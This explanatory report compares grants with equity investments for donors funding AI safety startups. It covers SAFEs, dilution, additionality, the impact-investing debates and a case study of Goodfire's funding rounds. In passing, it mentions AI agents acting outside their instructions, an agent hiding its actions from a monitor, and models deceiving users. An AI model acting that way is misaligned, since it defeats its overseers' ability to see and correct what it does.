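# Investing in AI safety startups or giving grants: how donors can compare the two

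## The choice a safety-concerned donor faces

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. For most of the field's history, a small group of grantmakers funded it. A grant is money given for a purpose, with no ownership and normally no repayment. Some organisations doing safety work are now companies, so a donor can also make an equity investment, which means buying a share of a company. The share is worth something only if somebody buys the company, or it lists on a stock exchange or pays its owners.

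Much of the technical work is called alignment. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes alignment research as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. The worry is that methods that work on today's models may stop working on more capable ones. Other people in the field try to understand what happens inside a model (interpretability), protect models from theft, draft laws or train new researchers. Others provide AI assurance, which means products and services that test, monitor, secure, certify or insure AI systems. Assurance looks the most like an ordinary business, and the choice between giving and investing comes up there most often.

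### A million dollars for a monitoring tool

Suppose a donor has $1 million, and three engineers want to build software that monitors AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code. The software would alert a person when an agent does something outside its instructions. Businesses that use agents might pay for it. The engineers have not yet registered a company or a nonprofit, and their choice may well depend on whether they are offered an investment or a grant.

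A nonprofit has no owners and must put any surplus back into its purpose, while a for-profit may pay its shareholders. In *Don't default to nonprofit*, Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a funding platform, writes that a typical nonprofit raises donations, spends them and raises more, while a typical startup raises money from investors, spends it to start earning revenue, and then lives on that revenue. Manifund adds that a nonprofit may charge customers but cannot legally sell shares. Many AI companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Manifund considers this duty helpful but not sufficient.

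If the engineers choose a nonprofit, the donor makes a grant. The two sides agree on a purpose and a budget, such as eighteen months of salaries and computing, and the donor does not get the money back. The donor has a grant agreement and usually the right to a report, but the nonprofit's board and staff decide whom to hire and what to build. The donor's influence comes mostly from the prospect of another grant, since an organisation that relies on donations has to ask for more, typically within three to twelve months by Manifund's estimate.

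A donor who chooses a company can invest in it directly, probably in the seed round. This is when a startup first raises a substantial sum from outside investors, often before it has revenue. A company is hard to value at this stage, so early investors often postpone setting a valuation by using a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which they pay now for shares that the company issues at a later funding round. The agreement usually includes a valuation cap, the highest company value that can be used to calculate how many shares the investor receives.

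Suppose the donor invests $1 million through a SAFE with a $10 million cap. A year later, new investors value the company at $40 million and invest $10 million. At that valuation, the donor's $1 million would buy 2.5% of the existing company, but the cap lets it convert as if the company were worth $10 million, so the donor gets 10%. The company then issues shares to the new investors, who own a fifth of the enlarged company ($10 million of $50 million), and the donor's stake falls from 10% to 8%. This reduction is called dilution, and it happens again at each later round.

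To turn the 8% into cash, the donor needs an exit, an event such as a sale of the company or a stock-market listing that lets shareholders sell. If a larger firm bought the company for $100 million before any further round, the donor would receive about $8 million, or less if later investors had negotiated the right to be paid first. Many startups never reach an exit, and then the shares are worth nothing. In the meantime, the donor has little say in the company, because a SAFE normally gives no vote until it converts and a holder of 8% rarely has a seat on the board. A donor who wants more say has to negotiate for it before investing.

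The donor could also put the $1 million into a venture fund that backs safety companies. This would make the donor a limited partner, an investor who supplies money to a fund but does not manage it and can lose no more than the sum committed. The fund's managers choose the companies, and they may turn the three engineers down. In a $50 million fund the donor's share is 2%, so if the fund invests $1 million in the monitoring company, only $20,000 of that is the donor's money. The donor is entitled to 2% of what the whole portfolio returns after the managers have taken their pay, commonly around 2% a year and a fifth of the profits. The holding is also hard to turn into cash quickly, since venture funds commonly run for about ten years.

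Tax favours the grant, because in the United States a donor can give to charity out of pre-tax income. Manifund calculates the advantage for someone who pays 37% as 1/(1 − 0.37) − 1, or 59%, so a donor with $1 million left after tax could have given about $1.59 million instead. Manifund nonetheless thinks the chance of growth matters more. In its example, a for-profit form adds a 10% chance of growing tenfold, which makes the expected size 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the original, a gain of 90%. With a 5% chance, however, the gain is only 45%, less than the tax advantage, and nobody knows whether the true figure for a given team is 5% or 10%. The calculation also assumes that an organisation ten times the size does ten times the good.

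A donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity, reduces this trade-off. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go, though the charity legally owns it. Some of these charities will buy company shares at the donor's suggestion. Any proceeds return to the account and can be used only for charitable purposes, so the donor can never keep the profit.

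### Who pays for safety work in 2026

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that works on problems close to the one our three engineers have chosen.

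Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with between $500 million and $600 million in 2025. The total counts some money twice because funders give to one another, and several of the figures are targets or guesses. The eight largest funders appear below, with Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 instead of Manifund's slightly broader count.

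| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Grants, and some investments in companies |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | Grants; owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Advises wealthy donors and runs funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M, not all for AI | Grants, and some investments in companies |
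| Astralis Foundation | not published | about $100M | Grants from a pool of donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grants, and some investments in companies |
| Lightcone Commons | began in 2026 | $45M | Evaluators advise several donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Fast grants from several donors |

Some of this money is less certain than the rest. By 1 November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it had described in June as nearly final.

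The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 as the giving vehicle of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026 but has already gone well past that. According to Manifund, its main round alone recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Tallinn accounts for $34.10 million, about the same as the $34.92 million that SFF reported for its whole previous round in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The other $29.03 million comes from Moskovitz, who also backs Coefficient Giving. SFF's growth is therefore his money, and the field has fewer independent funders than a list of thirteen names suggests. SFF also funds companies, deciding case by case whether to invest or to make a non-dilutive grant, which takes no shares in return.

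Government programmes are much smaller. The best known is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 and which now has £27 million. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, or roughly one in thirteen. Only part of its money is public, since OpenAI gave £5.6 million and Microsoft, Anthropic and several private funders also contributed. In the United States, two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run a programme called AI Forge. Its current call offers about $1.5 million each to university teams for a year's work, so our engineers could not apply without a university.

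Figures for venture capital are much less reliable. New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market reports, estimates in *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) that investors put $369 million into 20 deals in 2024 and $626 million into 25 deals in 2025. The median deal fell from about $18 million to $9 million, so a few very large rounds account for the rise in the total. Depending on how the firm defined AI safety, a safety-minded donor might not consider some of these companies to be doing safety work. If the estimate is even roughly right, investors put about as much into safety companies in 2025 as the philanthropic funders gave in grants.

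Most of that capital presumably came from ordinary venture firms, which invest for the return. A smaller group of specialist funds invests with safety as a stated aim. Halcyon Futures, for example, makes seed grants of up to $3 million to nonprofits and venture investments of up to $5 million, sometimes much more. Coefficient Giving has also started to buy shares. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient will by default give any shares it receives from AI and biosecurity companies directly to that charity, which buys mosquito nets, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in the companies that could affect its AI policy work.

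Far more money may be coming. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has also committed 5% of its stock to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Nobody has promised most of this money to safety research. Berger's figure covers all kinds of philanthropy, and the example Anthropic develops for its fund is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

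Grant funding could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the staff of the AI companies, hold much of their wealth in forms that depend on AI valuations. If so, a crash in those valuations would reduce grants from several sources at once. It would probably also hurt a startup that sells monitoring tools to AI companies, so a donor who already holds a lot of AI shares would increase their exposure to a crash by investing in one.

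### What the comparison turns on

With this much money available, the donor has to ask whether the $1 million adds anything. Coefficient Giving is inviting founders to apply for grants of $200,000 or more, and the monitoring team might raise its seed round from Halcyon or an ordinary venture firm within weeks. In that case, the donor's investment would mainly change who owns the company. Additionality is the part of an organisation's impact that would not have happened without this funder, and it can be close to zero even when the organisation does excellent work. The same test applies to grants, although Coefficient says its main constraint is a lack of staff time, so a donor could still add something by finding teams it has not had time to look at.

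The case for investing relies heavily on recycling, which means giving away or reinvesting the money that an earlier investment returned. In the example above, $1 million became $8 million. But that money might arrive in the mid-2030s, after the period that worries many donors most, and when the field has far more funding than it does today. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. The comparison depends on how much more, since eight times the money can make up for considerable delay, though not if it arrives too late to affect the outcome.

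A company also needs someone who will pay for its work. Manifund points out that a for-profit earns money only from excludable goods, which a seller can withhold from people who don't pay, and only from people who are able to pay. Monitoring software meets these conditions because the seller can limit alerts to subscribers. A published paper on why AI agents deceive their users does not, because anyone can read it. Neither does a watchdog that investigates AI companies, because it could hardly take their money. A donor who wants to support such work may find no company to invest in, which leaves only grants.

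Finally, funders shape the work by what they select for. A grantmaker will ask the three engineers how their tool lowers the chance of a catastrophe, while a venture investor will ask how many businesses would buy it and how large the company could become. The team may have honest answers to both and still build different products depending on who funds it. With a grant, it might spend its first year on rare failures that no customer has yet met, such as an agent that hides its actions from the monitor. If it took venture funding instead, it would more likely start with the everyday mistakes that companies already complain about, and whether it later worked on the rare failures would depend on what its customers asked for.

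## What it means for an investor to make a difference

Impact investors, who seek a social result as well as a financial return, all face the question of whether their money adds anything. *When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?* (Brest and Born, 2013), a widely used article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, addresses this by separating what the company does, what the investor's money adds, and what the investor adds by other means.

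Enterprise impact is the good or harm that the funded organisation itself does. The monitoring company's output is alerts, and its impact is the harm that people prevent because of them. Harm that a rival's software would have caught anyway doesn't count. *Is impact investing impactful?* (2019), by John Halstead, then head of research at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, uses Facebook as an example. Halstead points out that a company with millions of happy users may still have done harm if a better network would otherwise have taken its place.

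Investment impact is what a particular investor's money adds to the company's impact. Brest and Born say an investment has this effect when the company gets more capital, or cheaper capital, than it otherwise would have, and can put it to use. Investors can also have non-monetary impact by giving advice, making introductions, attracting other investors and holding the company to its purpose. *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing*, a longer version of the article, describes Vox Capital, a Brazilian venture firm with a seat on the board of Sautil, which sells employers information about free public health services for their staff. Sautil could earn more from employers with well-paid workers, so Vox tied part of its own profit share to how well Sautil served poor workers.

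Additionality is therefore the good the company does if the donor invests, minus the good it does if the donor stays out. Suppose the company would prevent 100 serious incidents, and there is a 90% chance that it would have raised the same money elsewhere. The donor can expect to have prevented 10, plus whatever good the displaced investor does with the money it kept. That extra good is probably close to nothing for AI safety if the investor is an ordinary venture firm, but it could be large if the investor is another safety funder, because the money will go to some other safety project.

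Investors can make a positive difference without a good motive, as those who wanted only profit did when they helped bring telephones to poor countries. But a good motive and a good company are not enough. Someone who buys shares in AT&T because telephones help people does not connect any new users, since the money goes to another shareholder. In *The G8 Task Force Report*, Brest compares such an investor to a child at a toy dashboard. Brest, Gilson and Wolfson (2016) call the wish to own companies one approves of "value alignment". A donor may reasonably care about that, for example by refusing to profit from a company that seems reckless, but it does not by itself make AI safer.

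### How one investor displaces another

Under the displacement argument, the donor's investment might change only who owns the monitoring company. If an ordinary venture firm would supply the same $1 million on the same terms, the company would hire the same people and build the same software without the donor.

This argument is very strong in public markets. Someone who buys a listed share normally buys it from another investor, and the company receives nothing. The purchase could still help by raising the share price, which would let the company raise the same sum by selling fewer new shares. But Brest, Gilson and Wolfson explain why the rise should not last. If two listed companies have identical prospects but only one does any good, socially motivated buyers may push up that company's share price. Investors who care only about returns will then sell its shares and buy the other company's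 until the prices match. Even investors who don't own the shares can do this, by borrowing some and selling them, which is called short-selling.

The evidence on how completely this happens is mixed. When a company joins a major index such as the S&P 500, index funds have to buy its shares, and the price is still higher three months later. Halstead said in 2019 that prices probably revert fully within about six months. But the summary of his earlier research, Founders Pledge's *Impact investing report* (2018), describes a disagreement among economists, some of whom think a substantial part of the effect may last longer. David Wood, replying to Brest and Born, objected to their description of public markets as essentially perfect and pointed out that shareholders can influence companies by engaging with them. But a donor with $1 million would have a negligible effect, if any, on the share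 price of a large listed company.

In a seed round, by contrast, few people know about the company, its shares do not trade freely, and nobody can short-sell them, so profit-seeking investors cannot cancel out a generous investor's effect by trading. Brest and Born list six frictions that can leave a sound company short of money. Two, weak legal systems and a lack of exits, mainly affect poor countries, but the other four could affect our three engineers. Investors may not have heard of them, or may assume that a company with a mission cannot make money. A venture firm may have rules that exclude them, or may find the deal too small to justify the cost of investigating it.

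Brest and Born think an investor who wants both market returns and impact is most likely to succeed by knowing something that others don't. A donor who understands alignment may see that the engineers' tool would catch dangerous behaviour that rival tools miss. That is a reason to prefer the company, but not to expect other investors to turn it down. To expect that, the donor would need to know something about its commercial prospects that venture firms have overlooked, such as a coming rule that will require companies to buy monitoring. Brest, Gilson and Wolfson advise scepticism about such claims, because private investors make their living by competing for this kind of information.

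Brest proposed giving investments traffic-light labels like those on food. Green would mark investments that accept a lower return or clearly reach a company short of capital. Red would mark most listed shares, as well as private companies that ordinary investors find just as attractive. Everything in between would be yellow. A seed-stage safety company would usually start as yellow, and its colour would then depend on who else wanted to join the round, which a donor can find out only by asking.

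Surveys have not shown how often impact investors pass this test. Impact Europe's *If We Want Impact to Matter, It Must Be Additional* reports that half of the European impact investors who aim for market-rate returns still count as additional. But the survey classifies investors by their strategies, such as patience, flexibility or a focus on underfunded sectors. It did not establish what would have happened to the companies without their money, so the true share is probably lower.

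### Accepting a lower return

One way to avoid displacing an ordinary investor is to offer terms that no ordinary investor would. In a concessionary investment, the investor knowingly accepts a lower risk-adjusted expected return than the market offers. A non-concessionary investment involves no such sacrifice. The distinction depends on the expected return when the investment is made, so a startup investment that loses everything may still have been non-concessionary.

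Brest and Born treat the concession as a gift of a known size. In their example, a clinic that would pay 8% interest on the market asks an investor for a one-year loan of $10,000 at 3%. The investor would give up $500 in interest, and should ask whether that money could do more good elsewhere, just as a donor considering a $500 grant should.

With shares, it is harder to be sure who receives the gift. Suppose ordinary investors would back the monitoring company through a SAFE with a $10 million cap, and the donor agrees to $20 million. The donor's $1 million now buys about 5% of the company instead of 10%, so the donor gives away around $500,000. That gift goes to the founders and other shareholders, who keep a larger part of the company, while the company still has the same $1 million to spend. Brest, Gilson and Wolfson warn about this outcome, and also about subsidies that distort the company's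 market. The concession would do more for safety if it paid for something that ordinary investors refuse to fund at any price, such as a year's work on rare failures before the company has a product.

Concessions can be expensive, though still much cheaper than grants of the same size. *What we learned*, a report by the consultancy NPC, examines the portfolio of Charly and Lisa Kleissner, two long-standing impact investors. The investments they made mainly for impact lost 2.5% a year over 11 years. At that rate, $1 million would shrink to about $760,000. These investments scored higher on NPC's measure of impact than the rest of the portfolio.

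A fund that promises market returns has fewer companies to choose from, because each must do good, need the fund's money and pay as well as any other investment. Brest, Gilson and Wolfson expect managers who cannot find enough such companies to sacrifice impact, intentionally or not, because their investors can measure returns much more easily. The managers also have a reason to keep a promising company to themselves, even when it could use money from a rival fund. Brian Trelstad, who also replied to Brest and Born, wrote that few investors can keep offering generous terms, extra support and rigorous impact assessments while covering their own costs, and he asked who was supposed to pay for it all.

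### The case for donating instead

The best-known argument against impact investing within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, comes from Hillebrandt and Halstead, in *Donating effectively is usually better than Impact Investing* (2018). They compare the careless impact investor to someone who pushes a paramedic aside in order to perform CPR. The patient survives, but would have done better without the help. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

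1. An investor should compare an impact investment with the best other use of the money, which means giving it to an effective charity now, or investing purely for profit and giving the proceeds later.
2. Companies that do a lot of good are hard to find, since they have to succeed both commercially and socially, and most attempts at either one fail.
3. An investment that pays the market rate is likely to displace an investor who cares only about profit.
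4. Avoiding this usually means accepting a lower return, and the money given up could have gone to charity.
5. Even on those terms, the investor may displace another impact investor.
6. The best charities set a high standard. In 2018 the authors put the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation at roughly $4,000.
7. So donating, now or later, usually does more good.

They allow that investing may be better than giving grants for someone who works on a problem that other investors neglect, backs companies early, accepts a financial sacrifice and knows more than other investors do. Their example is a company that everyone else has for some reason ignored, even though its revolutionary meat substitute is close to viable.

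*Effective Impact Investing*, by Mintz and Rissman, is the most detailed reply. Both disclose that they work in the impact investing industry, and they discuss only public markets. They say Hillebrandt and Halstead overlooked shareholder advocacy, in which investors use their shares to press a company to change. They cite four studies in which 18% to 60% of such requests succeeded. They also dispute that impact investors must earn less, since about 90% of studies find that companies with good social and environmental records perform no worse financially.

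Halstead conceded that the report should have covered shareholder advocacy in more depth, and said he had not meant to suggest that impact investing never works. He stood by the claim about returns, arguing that an investor who cares only about profit would never choose to have fewer options, and that the empirical studies were too noisy to overturn this. Hillebrandt added that under American rules at the time, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could file a shareholder proposal. If so, advocacy requires owning only a few shares, so it is hardly a reason to move a whole portfolio. This does little to help the donor with the monitoring company, since Mintz and Rissman mostly agree with the original report about private companies.

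Other readers raised objections that do apply to startups. One was that investors can reinvest the money they get back, though Hillebrandt and Halstead's comparison allows for this. Another reader argued that the supply of venture capital influences what founders choose to build, so investors who favour a field will in time bring more companies into it. This effect is real, but looking at one funding round at a time would miss it, and it is hard to attribute to any one investor.

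Donors can displace each other too, because a grant that fills a charity's budget may free the next donor to give elsewhere. Hillebrandt and Halstead accept this but think displacement matters less for grants than for investments, because nobody earns a profit by filling a charity's funding gap and a careful donor can check that the gap exists. In AI safety, where a few large funders talk to one another and are looking for more projects to fund, the difference between grants and investments may be smaller than they assumed.

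Two steps of their argument look weaker for the monitoring company than for impact investing in general. They treat profit and social good as separate aims that are hard to pursue together, but a company that sells good monitoring software does more good the more it sells, at least until customers want something else. AI safety also has no figure comparable to $4,000 per life. Their estimate that donations do more than ten times as much good came from comparing climate charities with the energy investments of a single fund, Acumen, and it cannot be used to compare the best AI safety grant with the best startup.

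### Could a foundation's investments match its grants?

*A foundation's investments could do as much good as its grants, potentially*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues nearly the opposite. It describes a foundation that gives away 10% of its assets in a year and keeps the other 90% invested. If the best investments do at least a tenth as much good per dollar as the best grants, the foundation's investments can do roughly as much good as its grants. At exactly a tenth, a foundation with $100 million would make $10 million of grants, and its $90 million of investments would do as much good as another $9 million of grants, or 47% of the total.

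The author gives two examples to support the factor of ten. The first is planting forests to absorb carbon, which in some places is limited only by money, so more capital means more trees. The second is a fund that backs small drug companies in countries where capital is scarce and helps them through the American approval process. The author estimates that investing a dollar in the fund does an amount of good within a factor of ten of giving it to a charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, before counting any money returned. That estimate assumes that the fund speeds up approval by six months to a year, and it applies only a moderate discount to the fund's claim that others would not have invested. The author has not published either model and says that writing them up could change the conclusions somewhat.

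Even if the factor of ten is right, it does not follow that the foundation's investments and grants do about equal good. The drug example measures the good done by investing a dollar once, and that dollar may stay invested for ten years. If so, the foundation makes only about $9 million of new investments each year, which do as much good as $0.9 million of grants, and the investments' share of the total good drops from 47% to 8%. The author mentions this problem but doubts that it matters much, while a commenter on the post pointed out that the effect could be tenfold.

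The claim also applies a figure for the best investments to the whole portfolio. The author accepts that such opportunities are rare and that a foundation would not want to put everything into a handful of funds. If a fifth of the portfolio went into them, the share would fall below 2%. A lower payout would strengthen the claim, since American foundations need to pay out only 5% a year, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

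The author is more confident in a more modest conclusion, that foundations put almost no effort into the impact of their investments and that some investments do far more good than others. The author estimates that forestry absorbs at least 100 times as much carbon per dollar as refurbishing offices saves. The author found essentially no impact funds for AI safety in the institutional market, and suggests that a foundation could start one by providing its first capital.

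### What the Mind Ease study found

Mind Ease, an app for people with anxiety, is a more detailed test of the factor of ten. The Total Portfolio Project (TPP), which helps altruistic investors weigh impact and returns together, assessed the app for an investor who could put $500,000 into the seed round and encourage others to follow, supply the whole $1.5 million, or not invest.

TPP measured the benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Averting one DALY is roughly equivalent to giving someone an extra year of healthy life. Hillebrandt, the co-author of the case for donating, estimated that the app would avert 0.25 DALYs per user. Another researcher, Derek Foster, estimated 0.01, mainly because he assumed milder anxiety and a benefit that faded much sooner. TPP leaned heavily towards Foster and used 0.02. The calculation for the $500,000 option went like this:

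| Step | TPP's estimate |
|---|---|
| Users if the company succeeds | 1 million in eight years, then at least 4 million more |
| DALYs averted per user | 0.02 |
| Chance that the company succeeds | 25% |
| Expected enterprise impact | about 22,000 DALYs |
| Increase in the chance that the company gets funded | 15 percentage points |
| Investor's impact | 3,300 DALYs |
| Investment per DALY averted | about $150 |

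TPP used figures of $50 per DALY for the Against Malaria Foundation and $860 for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. A dollar invested in Mind Ease therefore did about a third as much good as a dollar given to the best charity, and the investor could also expect a normal market return. TPP called this an impact return of 30%, because the same benefit would have cost about $150,000 in donations. Supplying the whole round had an impact return of 13%, because the extra $1 million raised the chance of funding by another five percentage points.

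The 15-point figure affects the impact return as much as anything about the app does, and it is based on general funding rates and expert opinion. If the true figure were 5 points, the impact return would be 10%. The investor went ahead and Mind Ease raised the rest of its round, but we can't tell from this whether it would have done so without the investor.

TPP also assumed that the investor had already divided their money between giving now and investing to give later so that an extra dollar did equal good either way. On that assumption, a dollar invested in Mind Ease is worth 1.30 (0.30 for the impact and 1 for the money returned), compared with 1 for a dollar donated. But if a returned dollar does less good than 70 cents donated today, donating is better. A donor who expects the decisive years for AI safety to come before the company is sold might well value a returned dollar at less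 than 70 cents.

The study also warns that investing is psychologically easier than giving, because the money may come back. Some people might therefore invest what they would otherwise have donated, even when the donation would do more good. The risk is smaller if the money comes from savings that would otherwise be in an index fund. Hillebrandt and Halstead agree that an impact investment is probably better for society than an ordinary one, but they object to using it in place of a donation.

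### When to accept less, according to economic models

*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2025) models the hardest case for an impact investor, in which companies can raise unlimited profit-seeking capital at the market rate. A socially responsible fund can still get companies to do less harm, but only if its rules let it trade some financial return for a reduction in harm, measured against what the company would do without the fund. A fund that only picks companies with good records does not meet this condition.

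Oehmke and Opp use a "social profitability index" to rank investments when responsible capital is scarce. If companies cannot raise all the money they could use, the best strategy is to help clean producers grow beyond the size that profit-seeking investors would finance. Responsible and profit-seeking investors then achieve more together than either would alone. For the monitoring company, ordinary investors could pay for the version that sells, and the donor could pay for the safety work those investors would leave out.

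Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor are more optimistic about ordinary responsible investing. In their model, many investors enjoy owning green companies and accept lower expected returns from them, which makes capital cheaper for those companies and shifts real investment towards them. Displacement is therefore incomplete when enough investors share a preference, but the model does not imply that one donor's $1 million would have a noticeable effect.

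Competition among socially minded investors can waste some of their money. *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) models investors who compete to own socially valuable companies, and finds that some strategies produce more impact and higher returns than the most common ones. It also finds that a company can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value, presumably because profit attracts capital from people who don't care about social value. Wong and Yu (2024) study lenders that offer green companies cheap capital. When these lenders put social well-being first, competition for their limited money intensifies, their loans lose some of their price advantage over ordinary capital, and some green projects go unfunded.

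In these models, accepting a lower return is worthwhile only if it causes a change that would not otherwise happen. Suppose the donor puts $1 million into the monitoring company on terms that make the stake worth only $700,000, giving up $300,000. If returned money is as useful to the donor later as it is now, the investment has to do more good than a $300,000 grant, which is much easier than doing more good than a $1 million grant. An investment that gets the company started could easily do that. But if a venture firm was ready to invest on ordinary terms, the main effect of the donor's investment is to transfer $300,000 to the other shareholders.

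## Whether safety startups would have been funded anyway

Companies usually announce who invested in a funding round and when, and sometimes at what valuation. A donor can use this information to estimate whether the round would have closed without them, though they can't know for certain.

Without the donor, the monitoring company might never start, might raise the same money six months later, or might raise it the same week from somebody else. Suppose the chances of these are 5%, 25% and 70%, and the company would prevent 100 serious incidents spread evenly over five years. If it never started, all 100 would happen, and if it started six months late, 10 would, so the donor can expect to prevent 0.05 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.5 incidents. A third of that comes from avoiding the delay, and the share would be larger if the worst incidents came early. These probabilities are invented, but a donor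 needs some estimate of the chance that others would invest and how long they would take.

### Reading a funding round

Before there is a product, investors can judge only the founders and their idea. Safety organisations have often started on grants at this stage. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records one such grant, to an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A funder is most likely to make a difference this early, because an offer of funding can decide whether people leave their jobs. Evidence is also scarcest at this stage, because nobody announces the companies that don't get started.

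There is more evidence from the seed round onwards. Some companies report that a round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than the company would accept. Apollo Research (2026) described its seed round this way, which is good evidence that it didn't need the last investor to join, but much weaker evidence that it didn't need the first. Many investors wait until somebody else has agreed to lead the round and set a price, so an oversubscribed round may have had no offers at first. Apollo's investors included Juniper Ventures and Macroscopic, which both back safety projects. An extra donor might have displaced one of them, freeing money for another safety company.

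The share of a round that ordinary venture firms supply is also evidence of whether the startup would have been funded anyway. If they supplied most of the money, the terms were evidently good enough for investors seeking a profit. However, companies rarely publish how much each investor put in, so outsiders end up counting investors instead. An ordinary firm may also have joined only because a specialist had vetted the technology.

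A short gap between funding rounds suggests that the company could raise money easily by the second round, but it doesn't establish that it could at the first, since the earlier money may have paid for the results that convinced later investors.

All of this evidence comes from companies that did raise money. The ones that most needed a donor may have closed, or never opened, so successful rounds make donors seem less necessary than they are. A donor who still has cash when venture firms retreat may also add much more than the same donor did a year earlier. In October 2026, for example, some investors cut their commitments to OpenAI during a sell-off in AI shares, and the company lowered its target for the round by $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

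### Goodfire from 2023 to 2026

Goodfire, which builds tools for examining and changing what happens inside AI models, raised three funding rounds in eighteen months. Its financing history is among the best documented of any safety startup.

| | Seed | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2024 | April 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amount | $7M | $50M | $150M |
| Valuation | not published | $200M | $1.25B |
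| Lead investor | Lightspeed | Menlo Ventures | B Capital |
| Specialist safety funds named | Juniper, Mythos | none | Juniper |

*Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the seed round about two months after the company's founding. Two of the investors, Juniper Ventures and Mythos Ventures, invest with safety in mind. The other firms named were ordinary technology investors. Goodfire hasn't said how much each put in, but the NFX investor directory lists one Juniper partner's usual investment as $500,000 and maximum as $1.5 million. If those figures applied in 2024, Juniper supplied between 7% and 21% of the round, an amount Lightspeed or Menlo could easily have covered.

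Goodfire's founders were also unusually attractive to investors. Eric Ho, the chief executive, had co-founded a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and Tom McGrath had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Tilde, another interpretability company founded in 2024, also attracted ordinary venture money, raising $8 million from Khosla Ventures, according to Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors. Goodfire's seed round would very probably have closed without the specialists, perhaps just as soon.

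Goodfire's next two rounds would even more clearly have been funded anyway. It raised its Series A eight months after the seed, and its Series B less than ten months after that. The same percentage of the company cost about six times as much in the Series B as in the Series A. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the Series B investors, and Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) identifies all three as new investors. Juniper invested again, but a fund of its size can hardly have decided whether a $150 million round went ahead. It presumably took part for the return, which it could recycle.

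Anthropic is a harder case. Menlo made its seed investment in Goodfire through a $100 million fund it runs with Anthropic, and Anthropic then invested directly in the Series A. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Few investors can judge interpretability research for themselves, so the approval of a leading AI company may have been worth more to Goodfire than its money. If a safety-minded investor made a difference to Goodfire after the seed round, it was more likely Anthropic than a specialist fund.

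The best opportunity to influence the company came before it was founded. In December 2023, Ho was still considering software for testing models, a service that attacks them to find weaknesses, an auditing business and a monitoring product much like our three engineers' (*Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Ho 2023). McGrath left Google the following March, and by June he and Ho had founded an interpretability company with Dan Balsam, a former colleague of Ho's. Someone who introduced the founders to each other, or who persuaded Ho to pursue a different idea, would have changed more than any investor in the seed round.

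But ordinary investors were already involved. Work-Bench's *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* recounts that the firm had known Ho for more than eight years and worked through ideas with him in the earliest days. South Park Commons, a community and investor for people deciding what to build next, had taken McGrath in when he left Google, and the company spent its first months there. To make a difference, a donor would have had to find Ho that winter and offer something that these investors didn't.

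A less well-connected team is a better prospect. Wisent, which builds tools for inspecting and changing a model's behaviour, had raised only £250,000–500,000 by August 2025, according to Contrary Research. One investment of Juniper's usual size could have roughly doubled what it had raised. Other investors may have had good reasons to stay away, so this doesn't show that Wisent deserved the investment. But a donor who understands the research could know something about such a company that other investors don't.

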